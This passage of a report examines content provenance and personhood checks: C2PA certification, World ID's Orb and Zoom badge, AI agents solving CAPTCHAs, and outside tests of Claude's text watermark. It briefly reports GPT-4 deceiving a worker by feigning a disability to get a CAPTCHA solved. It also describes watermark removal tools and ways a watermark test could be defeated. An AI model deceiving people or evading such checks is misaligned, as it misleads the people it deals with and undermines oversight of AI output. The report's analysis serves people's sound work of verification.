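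C2PA is more reassuring in its public FAQs, where it says that products meet "stringent technical and security requirements" and that administrators vet them. Golaszewski and colleagues found instead that version 0.1 of the program certified products "without technical review or defined requirements". Their claim about requirements looks too strong, since C2PA publishes security requirements for each level. But reading a company's description of its product does not test the product, so as long as applicants vouch for themselves, approval is close to a first-party check.

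### Microsoft's 60 combinations

A file can have a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint on record, and the three can give different results. Young and colleagues worked out what a checking tool could conclude from each combination. They assumed favourable conditions, in which an online service generates and signs the file in a secure data centre, and databases link each watermark and fingerprint to a stored copy of the manifest.

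The manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each. Of the 75 conceivable combinations, Young and colleagues list 60 that could occur. Grouped by the best evidence available, they come out as follows:

| Best evidence available | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attached manifest whose hash matches the file | 16 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches | 4 | High |
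| A watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash doesn't match | 10 | Low |
| A fingerprint match only | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | No claim possible |

Twenty combinations give high confidence, through only two routes. In the 16 cases on the first route, the other evidence makes no difference, so the file passes even if the watermark is gone and the fingerprint doesn't match. The other four cases depend on the watermark, which leads to the original when someone has removed the manifest or attached a false one. A fingerprint never gives high confidence by itself.

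Both routes end by comparing the file with a hash in a signed manifest, so a thief with the signing key or a signer who lies can defeat both. The watermark protects against losing the manifest but adds no evidence that the manifest is true.

The table counts kinds of result, not how often each occurs, so the figures don't mean that a third of all files will pass with high confidence. Young and colleagues expect most files to offer no usable evidence until more tools adopt C2PA. The compressed social media picture is one of the ten low-confidence combinations if its watermark survives.

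Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leaving the rest to forensic investigators, partly because a watermark result shown alone could make a real photograph look fake after a trivial AI edit. Most honest pictures would then get no result, and Young and colleagues acknowledge that people might come to distrust pictures without one. Even a perfect manifest may never reach the audience. In the study's examples from February 2026, LinkedIn automatically displayed the credentials of an AI-made test image. On Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the AI label appeared after the user chose to add it, so viewers had to rely on the person who posted the picture to disclose that it was AI-made.

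### Microsoft as the signer

In this analysis, high confidence means that the file is the one the signer signed and that the assertions are as the signer wrote them. Young and colleagues add that if Microsoft is the signer and both generation and signing took place online, "we can further affirm that those assertions are accurate."

This is reasonable from inside Microsoft, which runs both the image generator and the signing service and so can know what they did. An outsider sees only the signature, and the cryptography shows only that Microsoft signed the statement. To believe that the statement is true, the outsider has to trust Microsoft's systems and the administrators who run them, whom the study describes as motivated and trustworthy. When the statement is about what Microsoft's own product did, the outsider is relying on the company to vouch for itself.

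How much this matters depends on the statement. Microsoft's admission that its AI made a picture is fairly safe to believe, for the same reason as a Google watermark match. A claim that AI changed only a small part of a photograph takes more trust in the company's software. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a picture that left Microsoft's servers without a manifest would look like any other unsigned file.

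The study's preference for online signing has a sound basis. The owner of an ordinary PC usually has full control over its software and may be able to make a signing program endorse false statements. Users have no such control over software in a data centre, so signing there protects the manifest from Microsoft's users, though not from Microsoft itself.

### Companies that write the rules and sign the files

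The coalition has similar conflicts of interest. C2PA's steering committee has final authority over the Conformance Program. According to BriefGlance's *Tauth Labs Certified to Combat AI Fakes with C2PA Credentials*, the committee's members include Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Sony. Several of these companies build image generators, and Sony makes cameras. Critics can fairly object that the companies whose products need checking also decide what counts as a pass.

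Google has the most roles. It makes the Pixel phone, and its own certificate authority issues certificates for the camera app after confirming that the phone and app are genuine. The phone produces its own trusted time stamps when offline, and Google Photos checks and displays the finished credentials. Google also sits on the steering committee. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reports that Sherif Hanna, who co-wrote Google's article on the Pixel, is one of three co-chairs of the task force behind the Conformance Program. The Pixel may well deserve its Level 2 rating, but someone who doubts Google's honesty will find the company involved at almost every stage.

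C2PA replies that the system is open. Any organisation that runs a certificate authority and meets the published criteria can join the trust list. Outside authorities that have joined include SSL.com (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*, 2025) and DigiCert (2025). A company can use the standard without joining C2PA or paying a licence fee, and it can apply to have its products listed.

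This is a good answer to the charge that C2PA is a closed club, but a less convincing answer to the charge of circularity. An outside authority can refuse a certificate to an impostor and demand evidence that a particular device is secure. But it can issue certificates only to products that C2PA has already approved, and C2PA also decides which authorities belong on the list. Website security depends on a similar arrangement, in which certificate authorities have sometimes failed.

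C2PA's public rules also let Golaszewski and colleagues look for flaws in the standard without needing an invitation. Nobody outside Google can do the same with SynthID's secret image decoder. As of September 2025, C2PA had not requested any independent review of its specifications, although it pointed to two published ones, from the US standards institute NIST and from the National Security Agency with partner agencies. An outsider would have to test a camera or an image generator to find out whether it writes true assertions, and C2PA launched its program without requiring anyone to run such tests.

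## The case for certifying people instead of content

An account can deceive people without posting anything made by AI. A program might run a thousand accounts that only repost real people's messages to make a fringe opinion look popular. Neither a watermark nor a signed file history would reveal this, because the posts are genuine.

Supporters of personhood credentials want to check account holders instead of files. They expect AI to learn to imitate anything a person can do through a screen, which would leave websites unable to tell people from machines by their behaviour. But an AI model has no irises or passport, and it can't appear in person. An issuer can check someone once by iris scan, passport or office visit, then give them a credential to use anonymously.

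### Why puzzles no longer keep machines out

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website gives visitors to block automated programs. Researchers developed it in the early 2000s, when people could read distorted letters much better than software. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on ten kinds of CAPTCHA, including dragging a slider into place and clicking icons in a given order. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% of the standard puzzles.

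For eight of the ten kinds of puzzle, Song and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which accepted a correct answer only if the agent's clicks and drags were consistent with properly solving the puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6's score dropped from 88% to 24%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 45%. Watching how visitors solve a puzzle therefore still helped in June 2026, although AI companies have since released stronger models.

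Allowing retries removes much of this gain. An agent that passes 45% of the time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in three independent attempts. In *COGNITION* (2025), AI models solved an average of 42.3% of CAPTCHA tasks on the first attempt.

A pass on a standard puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a visitor is human. Even if people never failed, a pass would multiply the odds that the visitor is a human rather than the best agent by only 1/0.90, or about 1.1. A website that initially put the chance of a human at 50% would raise it to 53%. A pass on the stricter test would raise it to 69%, but only to 55% if visitors had three attempts.

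A program can pay a human worker a fraction of a cent to solve the puzzle. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-4 persuaded a person to solve a CAPTCHA by pretending to have a disability. Many websites use CAPTCHAs only to make abuse too expensive, so an occasional failure is acceptable. But cheaper AI weakens that defence too, and harder puzzles shut out more people.

### Issuing and using a credential

In 2024, a large group of researchers, including staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a general design for personhood credentials and last revised it in January 2025. Those companies' products contribute to the problem, but the group did not endorse any particular issuer, and readers can judge the design without trusting the group.

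The design has two requirements. Each issuer gives a person only one credential and limits theft or transfer with expiry dates or regular checks. Holders also use a different pseudonym with each online service, and nobody can link these pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer share their records. The group sketched one way to achieve this:

1. The applicant shows the issuer that they are a real person who hasn't enrolled before. The evidence could be an official document, a biometric such as an iris pattern, or the word of people who are already enrolled.
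2. The applicant's phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid credentials, and the private key stays with the applicant.
3. The issuer records that someone has used this passport or iris to enrol, which prevents a second enrolment. It doesn't have to record which key the person received.
4. When a website later asks for proof, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list. The website doesn't learn which one.
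5. The phone also sends a *nullifier*, a number that serves as the holder's pseudonym on that website.

In simplified form, the nullifier is

N = H(k, s),

where k is a secret in the credential, s identifies the website and H is a function that nobody can practically reverse. The zero-knowledge proof also has to show that the phone calculated N from a valid credential.

The same person always gets the same N on the same website, so the website can limit them to one account or stop them returning after a ban. On another website, s is different and so is N. Even if the two websites compare records, they can't tell from the nullifiers that they share a user. They may still be able to track the person in other ways, such as through their browser.

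The zero-knowledge proof shows that a key is on the issuer's list, but not that a person is behind it. Although the cryptography protects holders' privacy from the issuer, websites still have to trust the issuer to list only real people's keys. If an issuer added a thousand keys for people who don't exist, all of them could be used to produce valid proofs. Unlinkability would make the fraud harder to notice, because websites couldn't tell which keys the proofs came from. The group recognised that an issuer might subvert its own system and suggested outside audits.

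### Why the design needs several issuers

Suppose someone wants 10,000 accounts on a website that allows one account per credential. If people can get unlimited credentials, one person can supply them all. If there is only one issuer and it enforces a limit of one credential per person, the buyer needs credentials from 10,000 people. If the website accepts three such issuers, 3,334 people could supply enough.

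A single issuer would therefore limit abuse most tightly, but the 2024 group rejected that option. Anyone who distrusted the issuer would have to accept its terms or go without a credential, and losing a credential would be more serious because there would be nowhere else to get one. With several issuers, someone who doesn't want a company to photograph their irises could use a passport instead. The group thought this choice was worth allowing each person a few credentials.

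However, attackers can also choose their issuer. If two issuers check applicants carefully and a third accepts any convincing selfie, attackers will go to the third, because they need to pass only one issuer's checks. A website could require credentials from two issuers, but this would exclude everyone who has only one. The group suggested that websites could instead choose issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

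### World ID and the Orb

World ID is the largest attempt to put this idea into practice, although the 2024 group didn't assess whether it meets their requirements. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, enrols people using a white sphere called the Orb, which photographs their face and irises. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, the Orb also checks that the subject is a living person instead of a printout or other fake.

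The Orb's software turns the iris pattern into an *iris code*, a 12,800-digit binary number. TIME's *The Orb Will See You Now* reports that an app on the person's phone receives the code and a reward of about $42 in World's cryptocurrency. The phone also keeps a signed copy of the Orb's image for later face checks. In September 2026, World released an open-source toolkit for zero-knowledge proofs, according to *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026).

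To prevent repeat enrolments, World has to compare each new iris with those already enrolled, which requires a very low false-match rate. *How to save the internet* (Birchall, 2026) put the number of verified people at nearly 18 million in June 2026. If the system wrongly matched one pair of different people in a million, each newcomer would produce about 18 false matches. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a newcomer below 1%, the false-match rate would have to be about one in 1.8 billion. The company hopes to enrol everyone on Earth, which would require a rate hundreds of times lower.

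The eighteen million people with a World ID are only about 0.2% of the world's population. Having one may be good evidence that there is a person behind an account, but not having one is almost no evidence either way, as with an image that has no watermark.

World also lets users take a selfie or submit a government ID instead of visiting an Orb, and each company that uses World ID decides which check to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) explains that only the Orb gives what World calls Proof of Human. A website that accepts a selfie is relying on the kind of evidence that AI is increasingly able to fake.

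Authorities in several countries have objected to how World collects biometric data. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, summarises three of their orders:

- In May 2024, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told the project to stop scanning people, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".
- In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete biometric data collected there, because it had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent.
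- In October 2025, the Philippines' privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds.

These orders concern privacy and consent, and they don't show that the Orb mistakes machines for people. But an issuer that loses access to a country can't certify people there.

### Three pictures of the same face

World ID for Zoom, which became generally available to Zoom's business customers in October 2026, does more than prove that someone once enrolled. It compares the signed Orb image, a new selfie and frames from the person's Zoom video. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears on the video. Zoom says that neither it nor the other participants receive any data from the check.

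The table shows where the evidence comes from at each stage, from enrolment to the call:

| What World needs to establish | Who or what supplies the evidence | Likely role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A living person is present | The company's Orb | Helps to judge whether the person is real |
| The iris has a particular pattern | The company's Orb | May help to find and read the iris |
| The person hasn't enrolled before | The company's records and matching system | May help to produce the codes it compares |
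| The stored face image is genuine | The Orb's digital signature | None in checking the signature |
| The selfie shows the enrolled person | The user's phone | Compares the faces |
| The Zoom video shows the same person | The user's camera and Zoom's video feed | Compares the faces |

The entries on AI are partly inferred from how such systems usually work. For example, Ping Identity, another identity company, describes its face detection and face comparison as machine-learning tasks. Its system scores how likely two faces are to match, and someone has to decide what score is high enough. The system also has to detect *presentation attacks*, in which a fraudster holds a printed photograph, screen or mask up to the camera.

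Personhood credentials are supposed to avoid relying on behaviour that AI can imitate, but an AI model may still decide whether the face at enrolment is real. This doesn't make the system circular, because the model that judges a face can be unrelated to the one that faked it. An Orb also controls its own camera, which makes it much harder to fool than a website that accepts uploaded selfies. However, the relying party sees only a credential based on the Orb's report, not the person in front of the Orb.

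World offers to put an Orb in a client's office, where a manager could watch employees enrol. An employer might therefore have independent evidence that its employees were there, which a website lacks when it receives a credential from a stranger.

The three-way match has a clear advantage over an AI detector that searches the video for signs of fakery. If a fraudster joins a call with a deepfake of a finance director's face, the fraudster's selfie won't match the video, and the signed image of the real director should be on the director's phone. World describes this as a move "from detection to real-time proof of presence", according to Biometric Update.

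That description is too strong for the rest of the call and for later calls. After a single check, the badge stays on the Zoom account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days. Someone who took over the account during that time might be able to use the badge with a fake face. The check also covers video but not audio, according to CMOtech.

The Next Web (2026) adds that the comparison runs on the participant's own device. This protects privacy, but the person under suspicion then controls the hardware that compares the faces. The result is only as reliable as the attestation that the device is running World's genuine software. According to Biometric Update, a World product manager calls the system a "hardware-backed root of trust", which in this report's terms means that World's hardware is the trust anchor.

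### Altman's two companies

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, whose tools can produce convincing fake people. He is also the chairman and co-founder of Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, which sells a way to prove that someone is real. Torpey and Birchall both point out that progress at OpenAI can create business for Tools for Humanity.

Trevor Traina, the chief business officer of Tools for Humanity, disagrees that this is a conflict of interest. In an interview with Benzinga carried by Webull, he calls it "the absolute opposite", arguing that Altman foresaw the problem and helped develop an answer that any company can use. The same article lists Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, among those concerned that the overlap could undermine trust.

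Both positions are reasonable. Someone who expects AI to cause a problem may sincerely want to solve it, and the need for proof of personhood would exist without OpenAI. But even if Altman is sincere, the financial interest remains. Some of World's early partners also have a stake in its success. Pantera Capital, one of the first firms lined up to try the Zoom product, led a $52.5 million purchase of World's cryptocurrency in July 2026. The crypto arm of Bain Capital, another early partner, joined the purchase. Their support for World ID is therefore weaker evidence of its quality than an uninvolved bank's support would be.

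Objections to Altman's double role may justify distrust of his motives, but none of them shows that World has issued false credentials or given OpenAI's agents special treatment. His two roles give him an obvious reason to exaggerate the threat from AI or promote World ID as the solution. His reason to certify people who don't exist is less obvious, because doing so would damage the product if anyone found out. World could still benefit from inflating its enrolment figures, but so could any other company in its position.

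Relying parties depend on Tools for Humanity's own device to confirm that a person was present, and this is a more serious problem for them than Altman's conflict of interest. If he left OpenAI, the conflict would largely disappear, but the dependence would remain. If outsiders could check each enrolment independently, his motives would matter much less.

World has three main answers to its critics:

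- **Open code.** The company has published much of its software, and its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, cites this as a reason to trust the system. Outsiders can look for mistakes in the published code, but they also need evidence that each Orb runs it. Thompson's compiler showed how clean source code can accompany a sabotaged program.
- **Data held by users.** Traina told Birchall that the Orb encrypts biometric data, sends it to the user's device and then deletes it. This is a good answer to fears that the company keeps a library of faces and irises. It doesn't help a website to detect a false credential, and World still needs some record to recognise people who try to enrol twice.
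- **Decentralisation.** Traina wants World to become a protocol that "belongs to everyone". If unrelated organisations could build and inspect the hardware, people would no longer have to trust one company. For now, this is a goal and not a safeguard.

According to IAPP (2025), Altman has also answered privacy concerns by arguing that people need time to get comfortable with new technology. Familiarity may make people more willing to use an Orb, but it wouldn't make its evidence easier to check.

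### What a verified person can still do

Even an honest issuer with a perfect Orb can't control what people do after they enrol. They can sell or lend their credentials, let an AI agent act for them, or post machine-made content themselves.

Credentials are easiest to sell if a website checks them only when someone opens an account, because the holder can pass the check and then hand over the account. The 2024 group warned that this could lead to "authentication farms", where people do this for money. The limit of one credential per person still makes fraud more expensive. If people would sell for $42, the reward that TIME reported for enrolling, 10,000 credentials would cost $420,000, compared with less than $100 for human workers to solve 10,000 CAPTCHAs.

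Regular face checks make it harder to lend a credential, because the holder has to keep cooperating. But with a 30-day badge, someone who rents out a Zoom account may have to show their face only once a month. A seller's credential can also open one account on every website that accepts it, and unlinkable pseudonyms prevent the websites from combining their records to detect this.

People may legitimately want an AI agent to sell a bicycle or arrange a delivery, and the 2024 group listed such delegation as one of the main uses of personhood credentials. The agent could prove that a real person had authorised it without naming that person. A marketplace could limit each person to a few agents and ban anyone whose agent cheated. World's October 2026 tools for banks include agent verification, according to *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026).

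The credential now shows a relying party that some person is answerable for the account, not that a person is using it. That is enough for a website that wants to stop one buyer from taking 500 concert tickets, but not for a dating site whose users expect to talk to a human, because a member can enrol honestly and then let an agent write every message. The dating site would have to go back to judging behaviour, looking for signs of automation such as an account that is active at all hours.

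Accountability also has limits. A website can ban the holder's pseudonym, but a victim who wants to sue needs the holder's real name, which the credential is designed to hide.

A credential also doesn't reveal anything about the content its holder posts. One verified person can still publish a fake photograph or use an AI-generated persona to deceive someone on a dating site. The credential only makes it harder for that person to pose as thousands of others who support the story. In the Levy Armstrong case, proof that a human ran the White House's account wouldn't have helped reporters decide whether the picture was altered.

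A personhood credential can help when a content check gives a correct but misleading result. Someone who has lost their voice may use AI to speak, and a company that blocks AI-generated calls could mistake them for a scammer. A watermark reader would correctly detect a synthetic voice, while the credential would show that a real person was behind it. The 2024 group therefore saw the two approaches as complementary and suggested that people could attach personhood credentials to signed file histories.

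### Governments as issuers

Governments already certify people, and many do so in person. Modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing state has signed. A phone can read the chip and use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its owner has a valid passport, without revealing their name or passport number. The evidence then comes from a state instead of an AI company or an iris scanner manufacturer.

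However, a genuine chip doesn't show who is holding the passport. If people enrol from home, the issuer may ask for a selfie and use AI to compare it with the passport photograph. Turning the head or answering a question on request used to be good evidence of a live person, but AI can now produce fake video that responds to such requests. Enrolling at a government office avoids this problem, but not everyone can easily travel to one.

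A 2024 European Union regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet, an app that can hold official credentials and share selected facts from them, such as the holder's age. These wallets could support personhood credentials, but their main purpose is to prove who the holder is, whereas a personhood credential should prove only that the holder is a real person. Whether a wallet meets the 2024 group's privacy standard depends on its cryptography and on whether services can use details such as expiry dates to link a person's visits.

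A public issuer has some advantages over World. It can build on checks it already makes, and in a democracy voters and courts can hold it to account. India's Supreme Court has ruled that banks can't make people provide details from Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, to open an account. A private issuer may answer mainly to its investors. But about 850 million people have no official identification, and refugees may find it especially hard to get or keep a credential based on it. World scans irises, which nearly everyone has.

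Government credentials also give the state more power. If websites require them, a government can silence critics by refusing to issue or renew their credentials, or by making it hard for certain groups to qualify. It may also be able to force websites to hand over records. Strong unlinkability would limit what those records reveal, but people who fear surveillance may still stop speaking freely if they need a state credential to post.

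A state can also have a reason to certify people who don't exist. Governments have run fake accounts to influence opinion at home and abroad, and a government that issues personhood credentials could give valid ones to its own fake citizens. The state would be an independent issuer for checking an ordinary spam network, but the check would be circular for accounts the state secretly runs, just as it would be if World certified fake users of its own. To guard against this, a website would need a credential from an issuer outside that government's control, which is another reason to have several issuers.

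## The case for checks that outsiders can run or audit

A website that distrusts one issuer of personhood credentials can ask for a credential from another. But someone who wants to know whether Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote a report has to rely on Anthropic, because no one else holds the key to Claude's text watermark. Supporters of outside checking accept that a company may mark its own output and run the tool that reads the mark, as long as other people can test the company's claims about both.

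In August 2026, a dispute about Claude's watermark showed why advocates insist on checks that outsiders can run or audit. Users made accusations and Anthropic gave assurances, but neither side could produce evidence about the system Anthropic was actually running.

### What Anthropic promised and what users feared

Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate, to comply with the EU's AI Act. The mark applies worldwide and users can't turn it off. On 14 August, Anthropic said that Claude uses a version of Google's SynthID-Text. The company also said that the mark has no practical effect on quality, adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, and can't be traced to a person, organisation or chat.

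In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology blogger John Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, so a tool that picks between them to leave a hidden signal isn't always picking the best word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the concern that press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude to tidy it could end up with an AI signature on their own work. Anthropic replied that the mark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too little to detect, but acknowledged that the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

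Other users feared surveillance, and some set out to remove the mark. Stanciuc's *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools* (2026) reports that one removal tool soon had more than 14,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a star works like a bookmark. Some people cancelled their subscriptions. Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) puts the protest at dozens of posts on X and four customers whom Business Insider interviewed. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt*, Anthropic said cancellations hadn't increased, another claim that only Anthropic can check.

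Some customers already had a reason to doubt what Anthropic said about quality. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had admitted to engineering mistakes in its programming tool, Claude Code, after weeks of implying that nothing was wrong. This isn't evidence about the watermark, but it makes the doubts easier to understand.

Whether Gruber is right depends on how the watermark is configured. SynthID-Text has a *non-distortionary* mode, which on average leaves each word's probability unchanged. Even without a watermark, Claude would often choose at random between "leaped" and "jumped", so replacing one random draw with another shouldn't make its wording less precise. In the *distortionary* mode, the key makes some words more likely than they would be without the watermark, so Gruber's complaint is stronger. Anthropic's description fits the non-distortionary mode, but outsiders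 can't see the setting to confirm it.

### Who could settle each claim

*Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), a paper from Case Western Reserve University, sorts the competing claims by what it would take to settle them. Anyone can test some of them with public tools, others need the provider's cooperation, and nobody can settle the rest until new standards and auditing bodies exist. The paper also separates the published method from the deployed product. Anyone can download SynthID-Text and measure its effect on an open model, but those measurements don't show how Anthropic has set it up in Claude.

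| Disputed question | Can outsiders test the published method? | What would settle it for Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mark lower quality? | Yes | Matching outputs with the mark on and off |
| Does it add hidden characters or extra tokens? | Yes | Inspecting Claude's text and token counts, which anyone can do |
| Does it survive editing? | Yes | Editing tests against Anthropic's own reader |
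| How often does the reader flag human writing that Claude only edited? | Partly | A reader that reports its score |
| Does it identify users? | The published version carries no user information | An independent audit of the keys |

The question about hidden characters is the only one outsiders could settle for Claude itself, and Anthropic's assurance held up. This is mildly encouraging at most about the rest, because a company would be foolish to lie about something any customer can check.

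Nemecek and colleagues find that the mark largely survives light edits, but paraphrasing greatly weakens it and translation by another tool removes it. This is close to what Anthropic had said. Users had raised conflicting objections about editing, some calling the mark useless because anyone could remove it and others calling it inescapable. By these findings, neither group described the method accurately.

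They also blame the whole reaction on the lack of verification, which oversimplifies it. Gizmodo notes that some people who cancelled admitted they didn't want clients or schools to find out they had used AI. An independent audit confirming that the watermark works would have made those customers angrier.

### Testing the method on open models

To test the claims about quality, Nemecek and colleagues added SynthID-Text in its non-distortionary mode to two open models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, each model wrote one answer with the mark and one without it from the same *seed*, the number that starts the software's random choices, then a second unmarked answer from a different seed. Comparing the first two answers isolates the effect of the mark, while comparing the two unmarked ones shows how much answers differ without it. The researchers did the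 same with 364 programming problems, taking ten samples of each kind per problem.

They measured the prose in two main ways. The first was *perplexity*, which is how unpredictable a text is to another language model. Large increases can be a sign of worse writing. The second was an AI judge that compared marked and unmarked answers without being told which was which. For code, they counted how many programs passed their tests.

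| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity from the mark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity from a new seed alone | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Judge's win rate for marked answers | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked programs that passed | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Marked 200-token prose passages detected | 39% | 39% |
| Marked 400-token prose passages detected | 59% | 56% |

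The effect on prose was no larger than that of changing the seed. The results for code were less clear. Gemma's pass rate rose by 0.4 points, which is within the range of chance, but Llama's fell by 3.1 points, which probably isn't. Nemecek and colleagues describe the drop as "at most" three points, but three is their best estimate, and their confidence interval extends just past five, the limit they had set in advance for treating the results as equivalent.

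The detection rates are more of a problem for providers. The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of unmarked text, and it still missed most marked 200-token passages. At these rates, someone who thinks a 200-token passage is 50% likely to be marked should raise that estimate to about 97.5% if the detector flags it, but lower it only to about 38% if it doesn't.

The watermark was close to undetectable in code. Given one marked and one unmarked program, the watermark reader would score the marked one higher only 55–57% of the time, compared with 78–82% for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the mark, because the model had so little choice about what to write. The experiment suggests that watermarking code is a bigger concern for the provider, which has a legal duty to make its output detectable, than for users, who had worried that a watermark would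 spoil their code.

None of these figures comes from tests on Claude. The models were small, the prompts were in English, and the reader averaged the g-values, although Google also distributes a trained reader that may do better. Anthropic could run the same comparison on Claude by switching the watermark off for some test prompts, but outsiders can't.

### An outsider's attempt on Claude

In September 2026, Felix Desyatirikov of ITMO University in St Petersburg examined the easier question of whether someone without the key could tell that Claude had a watermark at all (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). Anthropic had already announced the watermark, so he knew what the test should find.

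SynthID-Text favours different words depending on the preceding tokens, so the published test has a model copy a phrase ending in a string of digits, then choose one of four words, such as the names of fruits. If changing the digits consistently changes the choice across ten phrases, a watermark may be responsible.

Desyatirikov ran this test on Claude Fable 5.1 in ten different configurations and never detected the mark, although the test worked on an open model with SynthID-Text. Experiments on that model suggested a possible reason. SynthID-Text doesn't mark a word when the tokens before it have already occurred. If the software also counts tokens in the user's prompt, copying a phrase from the prompt turns off the mark exactly where the test looks for it. A one-line change to the open software hid its watermark from the test. He doesn't know whether Claude works this way.

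He then redesigned the test so that the model had to assemble a 40-digit number itself. Fable's preference for one of the words varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that didn't yet have the watermark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and its refusal rate varied by digit. Under rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, the result was inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a 59-point variation in a similar test.

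Better evidence came by accident when Anthropic later added the watermark to the two comparison models. One of them developed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, without any refusals, which makes a watermark the most likely explanation. Even so, the final test alone used more than 13,000 responses, and the result was only a strong hint of something Anthropic had publicly announced. Outsiders could not realistically measure the reader's error rate this way.

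Since then, Anthropic has opened its reader to some outsiders. Renascence's *Anthropic opens Claude AI text detection to regulators, media, fact-checkers, and others* (2026) reported this on 2 September, and by December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also listed law enforcement, educational organisations and EU civil society groups as eligible. Part of Nemecek and colleagues' criticism is therefore out of date, because they wrote when Anthropic had only promised a reader. An approved researcher could now submit human-written and lightly edited texts and count the false alarms. But Anthropic decides which applicants to approve, and Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still can't test for the mark.

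Anyone can read a file's signature, because doing so doesn't require a secret. Claude attaches Content Credentials to the images it makes, and anyone can look for them with Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* page. The page checks the file in the user's browser without uploading it.

### One key or one for every customer

Even with full access to the watermark reader, outsiders couldn't tell whether the watermark can identify users. If Anthropic gave each customer a different key, the text would look the same and contain no name or account number. The company could still trace a leaked memo just by trying every key to see which one revealed a mark.

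If each of 100,000 customers had a separate key with a 1% false-alarm rate, a single memo would wrongly match about 1,000 of them. Keeping the chance of any wrong match below 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in ten million for each key. That would take longer texts or a stronger mark, but it is possible. Google's image watermark can already carry a payload that distinguishes one customer from another.

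Anthropic denies tracing its users, and nothing in the dispute suggests that it does. But outsiders can't tell whether the denial is honest. Users can't prove that the company is tracing them, and releasing more text wouldn't prove its denial.

Nemecek and colleagues conclude that no external test can tell the two arrangements apart, which may be slightly too strong. If two customers ran a reliable version of Desyatirikov's test and found that Claude favoured different words after the same digits, they would have reason to suspect different keys. But regular key changes would produce the same result, and two matching accounts wouldn't rule out special treatment for a third. Only someone who can inspect how Anthropic creates and assigns its keys can give a convincing answer.

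### Using a provider's key without showing it the text

A law firm may want to know whether a confidential memo contains a provider's watermark. With an ordinary watermark detector, the firm has to give the provider the memo and trust the answer. VOW, a system proposed by Luan and colleagues, removes both requirements. It uses a version of the green-and-red watermark, so the firm needs to learn which of the memo's tokens are green.

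1. Before using a key, the provider publishes a signed *setup record*. The record contains a public key matching the secret one, the exact rules for the test, and a list of the outputs that the provider promises to mark.
2. The law firm's software divides the memo into pairs, each consisting of a token and the few tokens before it. It keeps only one copy of any repeated pair.
3. The software disguises each pair with a random number and sends the disguised pairs to the provider.
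4. The provider applies its secret key to them and returns the results, with a proof that it used the key in the setup record.
5. The firm checks the proof, removes the disguise and learns which pairs are green. It counts them and runs the statistical test on its own computer.

To disguise a pair, the software turns it into a number h, chooses a random number r and sends hʳ to the provider. The provider raises this to the power of its secret key k and returns hʳᵏ. The firm can then undo r, which leaves hᵏ, the value that determines the colour. The provider never sees h, and the firm can't practically work out k because, in the number system used, powers are easy to compute but the exponent is very hard to recover from the result.

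The provider learns how many pairs the memo contains but can't read them. It can refuse to answer, but the firm's checks would catch a false answer. If the result later matters in court, the firm can hand over the memo and the record of the exchange, and anyone can confirm the result without the provider's help.

In Luan and colleagues' tests, VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token passages and wrongly flagged six out of a million unmarked ones. This is far better than the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues measured for SynthID-Text. But VOW gets its stronger signal by raising the probability of green words above what the model assigned, so Gruber's objection applies again. Luan and colleagues did find the quality of the text competitive with that of other watermarks, and they describe the extra computing as practical. The larger drawback may be that a provider has to adopt the scheme before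 generating the text, since VOW can't detect the marks that Claude and Gemini already leave.

The proof doesn't rule out that someone leaked the key or built the text by trial and error. A provider could still leave some outputs unmarked despite its promise, and testers would have to collect and check samples to catch this. Paraphrasing also substantially weakened every watermark that Luan and colleagues tested.

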